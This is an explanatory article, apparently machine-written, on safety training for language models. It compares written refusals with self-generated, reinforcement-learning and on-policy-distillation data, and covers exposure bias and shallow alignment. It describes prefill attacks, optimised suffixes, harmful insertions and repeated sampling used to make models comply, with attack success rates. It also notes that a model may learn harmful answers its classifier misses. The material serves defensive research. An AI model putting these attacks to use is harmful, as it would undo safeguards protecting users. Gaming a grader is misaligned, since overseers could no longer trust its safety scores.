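# Safety training on a model's own outputs compared with training on written refusals

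## What does it mean to train a model on its own answers?

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of ordinary text. Developers can teach refusal by giving the model good refusals to copy, written by people or by a stronger model. They can also let the model answer the harmful requests itself, then keep the acceptable answers, rewrite the bad ones, or correct them token by token. The two methods may produce refusals that look alike. Most studies that compare the methods directly date from 2025 and 2026.

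### How a language model writes and learns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the answer written so far, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities. A complete answer drawn this way is a rollout, and the same prompt can yield a different rollout on each draw. The *Definitions* appendix of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training after pretraining, defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The model is called the policy when it is viewed as this distribution.

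Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with given answers. A harmful prompt paired with a written refusal is called a refusal demonstration. At each position in the answer, the model receives the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, and the update makes the answer's next token more probable. The penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If a refusal begins with "I" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1.

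Preference training needs two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Some methods do this directly. Others first train a reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually covers the whole answer, so it gives little information about which token went wrong. The usual recipe, as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 10*, maximises the score, or reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a saved reference model.

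That penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its formula is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the possible outcomes x. Suppose an answer can open only with "Sure" or "I". A cautious model P gives these openings probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a compliant model Q gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then KL(P‖Q) is about 1.15 and KL(Q‖P) is about 1.36. Because the two directions differ, papers have to specify which one they use. If P is a teacher and Q is a student, the first direction mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while the second mainly penalises it for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher.

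### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"Training on the model's own data" can mean that the model wrote the prompts, the target answers, or the prefixes to which the correction is applied. Developers decide separately whether to supply each of these themselves or take it from the model.

Prompts mostly come from collections of harmful requests, but a developer can also ask the model to invent attacks, or select the requests that it handles badly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a dataset of the second kind, UnsafeChain, which supplies corrected answers to hard prompts that at first drew unsafe outputs. Choosing prompts this way does not by itself make the corrected answers the model's own. A refusal example also doesn't strictly need a harmful prompt. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built a model with an internal switch for refusing, and trained the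 switch by pairing refusals with ordinary questions, including one about data visualisation tools.

The target is whatever the update moves the model towards. It may be a text written by a person, another model or the same model. It may also be a set of probabilities for the next token, in which case nobody writes an answer.

The source of the prefixes is the least visible choice. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) separate what a student model should learn at a given prefix from where that prefix comes from. The same loss can be computed on prefixes from a stored answer or on prefixes the student has just produced. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a chess analogy. A novice who watches a grandmaster sees very strong moves, but in positions the novice will rarely reach. An expert teacher could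 instead grade each of the novice's own moves.

A developer can also mix the two sources by supplying the first half of a teacher's answer and letting the student finish it. Song and Zheng point out that the first half is still text the student didn't write, even though the student generates the tokens that follow.

### One request and the training items made from it

Take an invented request: "How can I get into my neighbour's house while they are away without leaving a trace?"

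The simplest training item pairs a harmful prompt with a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that." Feng and colleagues drew one at random for each prompt from a list of twelve. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their training items also need text for the thinking part. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that supply it. DirectRefusal uses a fixed thinking passage, while SafePath fixes only an opening phrase, "Let's think about safety first", and leaves the rest of the reasoning unsupervised.

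A human annotator would write a reply that fits the request, perhaps "I can't help you enter someone else's home. If you are locked out of your own, a locksmith can help." For a teacher-written example, the developer sends the same request to a stronger model and stores its reasoning and reply. The SafeChain dataset contains 40,000 examples made this way. STAR-1 also used a larger teacher model, and a judge model picked the best 1,000 examples.

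For a self-generated item, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model before training starts. A copy that tends to comply would probably explain how to get into the house, so Lee and colleagues use refusal steering, which puts an instruction in front of the request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The copy reasons and declines, and a safety classifier discards the result if it is unsafe (a form of rejection sampling). The stored item contains the original request, without the instruction, and the copy's refusal. It has the same format as the teacher-written item and differs only in the source of the refusal.

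A preference item contains the request and two answers. The worse answer might be the model's own explanation of how to break in, and the better answer might be a refusal from any of the sources above.

In reinforcement learning, the dataset stores only requests, and the current model generates the answers during training. Suppose it produces four rollouts for one request, three that give advice and one that declines, and a safety classifier scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. The refusal scores above the average of 0.25, so training makes it more likely and the other three less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares scores within a group this way.

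On-policy distillation also stores only the request, but it gives a correction at every token. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. The procedure for the burglary request runs as follows:

1. The current model, the student, samples a rollout without any safety instruction. It might begin "Sure, first check whether".
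2. A frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher. It receives the request, an instruction to refuse, and the student's prefix.
3. At each position the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token. Before the first token it might strongly favour "I" over "Sure". After "Sure, first" its probabilities describe how a model under instruction to refuse would go on from that bad start.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at all of these positions, by reducing the KL divergence between them.

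For harmless requests, the teacher gets a different instruction to help without adding safety disclaimers. The student receives neither instruction during training or use.

The prompt is the same throughout, so these approaches differ only in the other two choices:

| Approach | Source of the target | Source of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The designer's list of sentences | The template |
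| Human-written refusal | An annotator | The annotator's text |
| Teacher-written refusal | A stronger model | The teacher's text |
| Self-generated refusal | A frozen copy of the model, told to refuse | The frozen copy's text |
| Preference pair | Any source for the better answer, often the model for the worse | The two answers |
| Reinforcement learning | No target text, only a grader's score | The current model's rollouts |
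| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities for each next token | The current model's rollouts |

### Why self-generated data become off-policy

The term "on-policy" has a strict and a loose sense. In the reinforcement learning literature, according to the RLHF Book, on-policy data come from the exact current state of the model. Writers on preference training use the term more loosely to include answers from the same version of the model, such as a checkpoint saved before the training in question began. A dataset of self-generated refusals is on-policy in the loose sense, but it stops being on-policy in the strict sense almost immediately once training starts updating the model.

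The frozen copy and the model in training start with identical weights, but the first update changes the model's weights and leaves the dataset as it was. Lee and colleagues trained for three passes over their data, so by the last pass the model was learning from answers generated many updates earlier. They list as a limitation of their method that the dataset becomes increasingly off-policy during fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues class fixed self-generated answers as off-policy from the outset, along with answers from humans and external models.

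Refusal steering makes the training data differ from what the model would normally write, even before the first update. The frozen copy wrote its refusal with an instruction to refuse in its prompt, but the model in training has to produce that refusal without the instruction. If the uninstructed model nearly always explains how to enter the house, the stored refusal is in its own style but is still a text it would seldom have written. The mathematical analysis in *ThinkSafe* has a separate term for this distortion.

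The freshness of samples also varies. Large training systems may generate rollouts with weights a few updates old, a delay that Song and Zheng call policy lag. A teacher can score an old rollout again, which updates the target, but the prefixes still come from the older weights. It is still useful to distinguish on-policy data, which the current weights generate during training, from self-generated data, which a frozen copy generates once.

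### How researchers measure the outcome

The main safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that get a harmful answer. Some papers call it the harmful-response rate when the requests are undisguised. HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak are collections of prompts used to measure it. An adaptive attack adjusts to the model under test, for instance by rewriting the request after each failure.

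The mean attack success rate (ASR) can understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. Suppose there are 100 harmful tasks with ten attack attempts on each, and exactly one attempt per task succeeds. The mean ASR is 10%, but an attacker who makes all ten attempts completes every task. Fu and colleagues therefore also report pass@N, the share of tasks on which at least one of N attempts works, which would be 100% here for N = 10.

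Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test for it, has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, but a crude filter will reject it because of the word "kill". The safety tax is the loss of reasoning or other ability that safety training causes. Researchers usually measure it by pass@1, the share of mathematics, science or programming problems that the model solves in a single attempt. A high pass@1 is good, unlike a high pass@N for attacks, despite the similar names.

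Separate harmful-response and over-refusal rates are more informative than either composite safety score. *ThinkSafe* averages three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. The OPSA score is one minus the mean of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates, so higher is better. A useless model that refused everything would get 25% on the *ThinkSafe* average, which looks respectable, and 60% on the OPSA score.

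Both papers use a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to filter self-generated training answers and to judge harmfulness in the final test. A model trained on answers the classifier accepts may score well partly because it has learned to give harmful answers that the classifier misses. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute harmfulness figures depend on the classifier.

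Another measure, perplexity, describes the training data and does not directly measure safety. It shows how poorly a given model predicts a text, and a value of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. Low perplexity under the original model suggests that the training answers are close to what that model would write anyway.

### Why designers wrote refusals, and why some turned to samples

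Written refusals let designers read every sentence before training and decide whether a refusal should apologise, give a reason or point to help elsewhere. In principle, they also work for a model that has never refused anything. Self-generated data lack this advantage. Lee and colleagues warn that their method assumes some safety knowledge left from earlier training, which a model that has only been pretrained may not have.

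People were also the only source of high-quality answers when developers trained the first models with human feedback, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 7*. He says that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to write these answers, and that this changed with models of the GPT-4 class. After that, model-written data were cheaper and much faster to collect than human-written data.

Developers moved from human writers to teacher models to save money, but there are three other reasons to train a weaker model on its own answers. The first is that a teacher's refusal carries the teacher's style of reasoning, and a student that learns to imitate it may lose some of its own ability. The second is a hypothesis from Lee and colleagues that a model which complies with a harmful request can often still recognise the harm, so training has to bring out a behaviour more than teach a new one.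 The third applies to every fixed answer, whoever wrote it. A stored refusal contains only the prefixes of a refusal, but a model in use has to continue from whatever it has already written, including "Sure, first". This mismatch is called exposure bias.

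## Why would a model trained on perfect refusals fail once it has begun to comply?

Exposure bias is a problem from imitation learning that was known long before anyone trained chatbots to refuse. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. The recordings cover the situations a good driver gets into. When the program drives, its small errors take it into situations the recordings don't cover, such as being halfway onto the verge. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that training a language model on reference text is behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. The prompt and prefix are the situation, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the reference text is the expert.

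### How one error can turn into many

Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. In the expert's own situations, a trained learner picks a different action from the expert at an average rate of ε per step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

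J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If each error affected only one step, the extra loss would be at most Tε. The second factor of T allows for an error that spoils every step after it.

The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Ross and Bagnell found one where the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(expert) + T²ε. This expression fits a learner whose errors all fall on the first step. An average error rate of ε over T steps then means a rate of εT on that step, and a learner that errs there incurs the full cost at all T steps. Refusals resemble this case, because the opening tokens largely determine whether the answer will be safe.

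Kääriäinen gave a milder example in 2006, which Ross and colleagues quote. The expected number of errors in a sequence of length T is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

This formula comes from a sequence built from two symbols, in which each correct symbol depends on the one before it. An error persists until a second error reverses it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of errors is 50 − 45.8 + 0.5, or about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. The chance of a wrong symbol rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 9% at the hundredth.

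A better bound is available for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the damage is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Both cases occur with harmful requests. An expert who takes over after "Sure, first check whether" can still decline, leaving only one odd sentence, but can't take back a full set of working instructions that the model has already given.

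To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.
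3. Ask the expert for the right action in each recorded situation.
4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

They proved that, with unlimited samples and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of these policies performs almost as well in the situations it encounters as the best single policy does across all the situations collected. On-policy distillation is similar, with the teacher in place of the expert.

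### What refusal demonstrations leave out

Refusal demonstrations contain only refusing prefixes, so the loss has no term for what should follow a compliant opening such as "Sure, first check whether". Training changes the model's behaviour after such an opening only as a side effect.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls the result shallow safety alignment. It describes an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but each later token a probability of 1 once the first is in place. The harmful answer as a whole has probability 0, so the model looks safe, but it will complete the answer for anyone who can supply the first token.

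A user can write the start of the model's reply, called a prefill, and the model then continues from it. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it as a feature for steering Claude. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The model gave no harmful answers without an attack. When they prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and when they prefilled 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

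Prefilling can also reduce harmful answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, answered 69% of the same instructions harmfully, but only 2% when Qi and colleagues prefilled "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has only been pretrained can therefore already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests just by making the opening words of a refusal likely. Chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

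Qi and colleagues explain why neither common kind of training corrects this failure. People who write demonstrations do not naturally begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful prefix, so training hardly ever penalises what it would do after one. On-policy data is therefore limited, because it includes only the prefixes that the current model produces, and harmful ones become rare as training succeeds.

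*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation, that training makes only small updates on tokens the model already predicts well. With the usual loss, the update to a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 0.2 therefore gets an update 80 times larger than one at 0.99. After "I'm sorry, but I", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so most of the learning happens at the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the later tokens are nearly certain, both SFT and DPO, a common preference method, leave the model almost unchanged at those positions. Their measurements on two Llama base models support a weaker version of this claim. Next-token probabilities rose sharply after the opening of both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off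 at around 0.5, well below near-certainty.

If this explanation is right, training on a fixed dataset of the model's own refusals won't make safety training any deeper. The model can predict those refusals more easily than someone else's, so training on their later tokens should change it even less. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

### Writing the missing prefixes by hand

A designer can also invent the missing prefixes. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. For the burglary request, the text might read "Sure, first check whether I cannot fulfil your request." Only the refusal counts towards the loss, so the model does not learn to write the harmful part. In half of the examples k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal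 demonstration, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

They used 256 such triplets to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions with answers from the original model, so the harmless part of the data was self-generated. The results were as follows:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
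| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, an optimised string added to the prompt (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training slightly reduced the model's general helpfulness. Its win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model remained vulnerable to an attacker who could fine-tune it on harmful examples.

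These examples are about as off-policy as data can be. Qi and colleagues point out that the text is not coherent, and that neither a human annotator nor a model would be likely to write it. Training on them still worked because they covered situations that natural data left out. The method's weakness is that the designer has to guess which situations those are.

Lyu and colleagues showed how much that guess matters. Their random insertion attack lets the answer begin as a refusal, then places a short harmful passage at a random point and asks the model to continue. They compared ordinary refusals, recovery examples with a harmful opening, and a third kind of training that uses harmful passages inserted into refusals. For each request in the third kind, they tried 32 insertion points and trained on the one where the current model most favoured carrying on with the harmful answer. The designer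 supplies the text in this method, but the model's current weights determine which example it trains on. All the runs started from Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training data | ASR, harmful opening of 25 / 100 tokens | ASR, harmful insertion of 25 / 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Worst of 32 insertions | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

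Training on additional ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both attacks. Each of the other methods worked best against the attack that resembled its training data, although recovery examples also gave substantial protection against insertions.

The length of the harmful text is another limit on recovery training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models' answers with up to thousands of harmful tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks, while a version trained with recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time. This is a large gain, especially since the original recovery examples contained no more than 100 harmful tokens, but about half of the attacks still succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the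 time after only 100 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some answers that changed course more gradually.

The same experiments suggest that these models could still recognise the harm. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even 500 tokens into the answer. A simple classifier using the internal activations of open models at that marker could also separate harmful from harmless answers almost perfectly. The models had therefore kept the ability to refuse but had learned to use it at the start of a turn.

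Later methods try to move the decision about whether to comply away from the opening words. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), researchers at Meta and elsewhere start the model off with generated flawed reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for returning to a safe and helpful answer. The model therefore practices on-policy recovery from an off-policy prefix. They report better resistance to attacks and less over-refusal, with reasoning ability intact. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the intervention early but has the model write an explicit assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. In October 2026, that paper still described the safety training of current models as shallow.

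### Do errors compound in real language models?

The T²ε bound describes a worst case, and researchers disagree about how close language models come to it. Arora and colleagues measured how errors grow in GPT-2, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the expert. They generated continuations of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, as the theory predicts, but stayed far below the worst case. Over hundreds of tokens, the worst case would allow hundreds of times as many errors as a model would make if its errors did not compound. GPT-2 made about 61% more errors than such a model when it always chose the most likely token, and about 39% more with ordinary sampling.

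Their work also shows that perplexity measures only the average error on correct prefixes, so it cannot detect errors that build up when the model continues its own text.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a model either a real Wikipedia prefix or one it had written, and compared the quality of the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefix should have led to much better text. Automatic scores differed by about 1%, and human ratings by about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the prefix. The gap did not grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Replacing 30% of the prefix's words at random lowered quality by around 10%, but the text improved again as the model kept writing. The researchers call this self-recovery, and suggest that a model's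 own errors usually stay within its "comfort zone".

The two studies used different measures and different lengths, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither tests the failure that matters for refusals. In the experiments of He and colleagues, recovery means returning to fluent and sensible text. "Sure, first check whether" is already fluent and sensible, and a model with a strong tendency towards coherence will finish the sentence. The same ability that helps a model recover from random errors can therefore lead it to continue a harmful answer. "Compounding errors" is also a slightly misleading description of a failed refusal, because the model has learned very well how to continue a helpful answer but lacks training in when to break one off.

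There is newer evidence that a model's past errors can cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long chains of simple steps and found that they performed better when the software removed older turns, including the mistakes in them, from the context. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Results from older chat models may therefore not apply to reasoning models. However, the tasks involved lookups and sums, and reasoning that helps a model catch an arithmetic mistake may not help it recognise that it should stop complying.

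### When copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the theory itself. They show that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT uses, can avoid the penalty for long sequences. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

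J stands for reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward for a whole task, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T does not appear. The proof is based on the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. A departure can lower the total reward by at most R, however early it comes, and training on whole demonstrations with this loss keeps the chance of a departure small.

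Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better for every class of policies. In their experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences did make it worse, which they attribute to the more complex expert those sequences require.

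Several of the proof's assumptions fit refusals well. SFT uses the right loss, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position, as the proof requires. If a judge marks each complete answer as safe or unsafe, R is 1. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the expert exactly. This is plausible for a large network but hard to check. The assumption of a consistent expert fails because people word refusals in many ways. For a varied expert, the bound still doesn't depend on T when R is fixed, but the error shrinks only as 1/√n. With a few hundred or a thousand demonstrations and a very large set of possible policies, such a bound may guarantee very little.

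The guarantee's most important condition is that the learner writes the whole answer itself, in response to prompts like those in the training data. A prefilled answer breaks this condition because it puts the model at a point that the expert would never have reached. A disguised request breaks it because the prompt no longer resembles the training prompts. The T²ε bound does not apply in these cases either. Theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect written refusals to fail on ordinary harmful requests, which is consistent with Llama-2-7B-Chat giving no harmful answers on HEx-PHI. The main reason to train on compliant prefixes is to defend against attackers who can create them.

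Attackers can also get a compliant opening by sampling repeatedly. If a model begins to comply in 1% of its rollouts, someone who samples 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such opening. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on whether the model continues to comply.

### Real mistakes and invented ones

Recovery examples use bad prefixes that a designer invented, whereas DAgger uses ones that the learner produced. The cleanest comparison of the two comes from outside safety. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), Qiu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to answer complex questions by finding several documents in sequence, where each search depends on the documents already found. Ordinary training shows the model only correct search histories, but in use, 70% of the histories for questions that need four documents contained a wrong document by the third step.

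Qiu and colleagues kept half of the training data as correct histories and varied the other half. The table gives the share of questions for which the model found every necessary document within its top five results:

| Other half of the training histories | All documents found |
|---|---|
| Correct histories only | 44.6% |
| Invented errors | 47.9% |
| The model's own errors, collected once before training | 48.4% |
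| The model's own errors, collected again in every pass | 50.5% |

Invented errors closed about half of the gap between the first and last rows. Real errors collected once added almost nothing, and the rest of the gain came from updating the errors as the model changed. Drawing fresh invented errors in every pass did not help, so variety alone does not explain the benefit of updating.

The final step of that gain is less certain than it appears in the table, because each row is a single training run. The last method averaged 49.3% over five runs, so its run in the table was lucky, though the other rows used the same random seed and may have been lucky too. A separate test, in which Qiu and colleagues gave all the models the same histories, provides firmer support for the mechanism. When a history was correct, the models did about equally well, finding a missing document 67% to 69% of the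 time. After two or more errors, the model trained only on correct histories succeeded in 14.5% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on errors collected once and 29.2% for the one trained on updated errors.

The analogy with refusals is imperfect because the dataset for this retrieval task lists the documents each question needs, so the right next step is always known. No such list gives the right next token after "Sure, first check whether". A developer who doesn't want to use human writers or a stronger model has to get that token from the same model that has just begun to comply.

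## How can a model that complies supply its own refusals?

A developer can collect a model's own refusals by rejection sampling, keeping only its safe answers to harmful requests. But a model that needs safety training produces few safe answers. If it refuses a request once in a thousand attempts, the developer needs a thousand samples on average to get one refusal. With a fixed number of attempts per request, the dataset fills up with requests that the model already refuses, and the model learns the least from those.

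### Training on the answers that pass

Researchers met the same shortage when they trained models to reason, because a weak model gives few right answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated the following loop until performance stopped improving:

1. The current model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
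2. The software keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer and discards the rest.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on what remains.
4. The newly trained model attempts the problems again.

Training only on the model's right answers approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 0 cancels the update from a wrong answer, so discarding that answer has the same effect. But problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training, and after a few rounds the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore told the model the right answer to each problem it had failed and let it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then deleted the hint from the stored prompt, so that training treated the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. After 16 rounds, the model solved 89.5% of a set of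 addition problems, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written reasoning.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop to fit a model to human preferences. It generated a batch of samples once and reused it for training, which takes less compute than generating new answers throughout. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the method by scoring each answer 0 or 1, and applied it to mathematics and programming. Safety training can use the same loop with a classifier in place of the answer key, although a classifier is much less reliable.

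### How ThinkSafe builds its dataset

ThinkSafe combines rejection sampling with refusal steering. Its instruction to refuse works like the hint in STaR. Lee and colleagues took their prompts from *SafeChain*, a dataset by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) with 17,888 harmful prompts and 22,112 harmless ones. As in the burglary example, a frozen copy of the model answered each harmful prompt under the refusal instruction. It answered the harmless prompts without any instruction. Lee and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, including its reasoning, and kept those that Llama Guard 3 classified as safe. They then removed the refusal instruction and fine-tuned the model on both sets together using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Like ThinkSafe, Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment show a model written rules while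 it produces training answers.

Lee and colleagues tested two families of open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3, from Alibaba, and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. One attempt per prompt was usually enough to get an answer that passed the filter. The filter rejected 4.8% of the steered answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.2% of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had the highest rejection rate, at 12.9%.

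These low rejection rates show that the models can refuse when told to. They are weaker evidence that a complying model can still recognise harm, because the instruction already states that the prompt is harmful. On Qwen3-0.6B, the instruction worked about as well after the prompt as before it, but safety was worse when the instruction also called for evaluating risks or examining the user's intent.

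The stored reasoning usually helps too. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the refusals, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's safety average (lower is better) rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-0.6B's average instead improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but its reasoning performance fell by two points.

### How far the new answers are from the old model

*ThinkSafe* also gives a mathematical argument for using the model's own refusals. For a given prompt, let p_ref be the frozen copy's probability distribution over whole answers, and let α be the probability that the filter accepts an answer drawn from it. If we remove the rejected answers and divide the remaining probabilities by α, we get p_ref⁺, the distribution that rejection sampling produces. Lemma 4.1 says that for any distribution r made up only of accepted answers,

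KL(r‖p_ref) = −log α + KL(r‖p_ref⁺)

The proof uses the fact that p_ref equals α times p_ref⁺ on accepted answers. Substituting this into the sum separates the logarithm of α from the rest. The first term comes from excluding the rejected answers and is the same for every r. The second term is zero only when r is p_ref⁺, so of all the targets that pass the filter, the model's own accepted answers are the closest to the original model.

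Suppose a user asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house. The model explains how with probability 0.90, refuses briefly with probability 0.08, and refuses and gives reasons with probability 0.02. The filter accepts both kinds of refusal, so α is 0.10 and the first term is 2.30 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Of the model's own refusals, 80% are brief and 20% give reasons. A teacher whose refusals are 10% brief and 90% reasoned adds 1.15 nats.

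Steering also changes the mix of refusals. Suppose the instruction brings the copy's probability of complying down to 0.10 and raises each kind of refusal to 0.45. The filter now accepts nine times as many answers, but half of them are reasoned:

| Source of refusals | Brief / reasoned | Added KL | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, filtered | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 2.30 |
| The model's own, steered and filtered | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.53 |
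| Teacher | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.15 | 3.45 |

Steering would add no divergence if it multiplied the probability of both refusals by the same factor, giving 0.72 and 0.18. But it could also add more than the teacher does. If the instruction made 98% of the copy's refusals reasoned, the added divergence would be 1.48 nats.

For a whole dataset, let λ be the share of harmful prompts. Let G_b and G_h be the teacher's average added cost on harmless and harmful prompts, and let H be the average cost added by steering. ThinkSafe's targets are closer to the original model than the teacher's when

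(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h > λH

ThinkSafe samples its answers to harmless prompts without an instruction, so steering doesn't distort them. Its training data can therefore be less distorted overall than a teacher's, even if steering distorts the refusals more than a teacher would.

Since H is hard to measure, Lee and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the average of log(1 + V). Steering multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by some factor, and V is the variance of these factors divided by the square of their mean. In the example, steering multiplies the probability of brief refusals by 5.6 and that of reasoned ones by 22.5. V is 0.56 and the bound is 0.45, about twice the actual H of 0.22.

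ThinkSafe's evidence that real data meet the condition is indirect. Its training answers had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for the teacher-written answers in STAR-1. The lower perplexity fits the theory, but repetitive answers also lower perplexity, so the comparison does not isolate the KL divergence.

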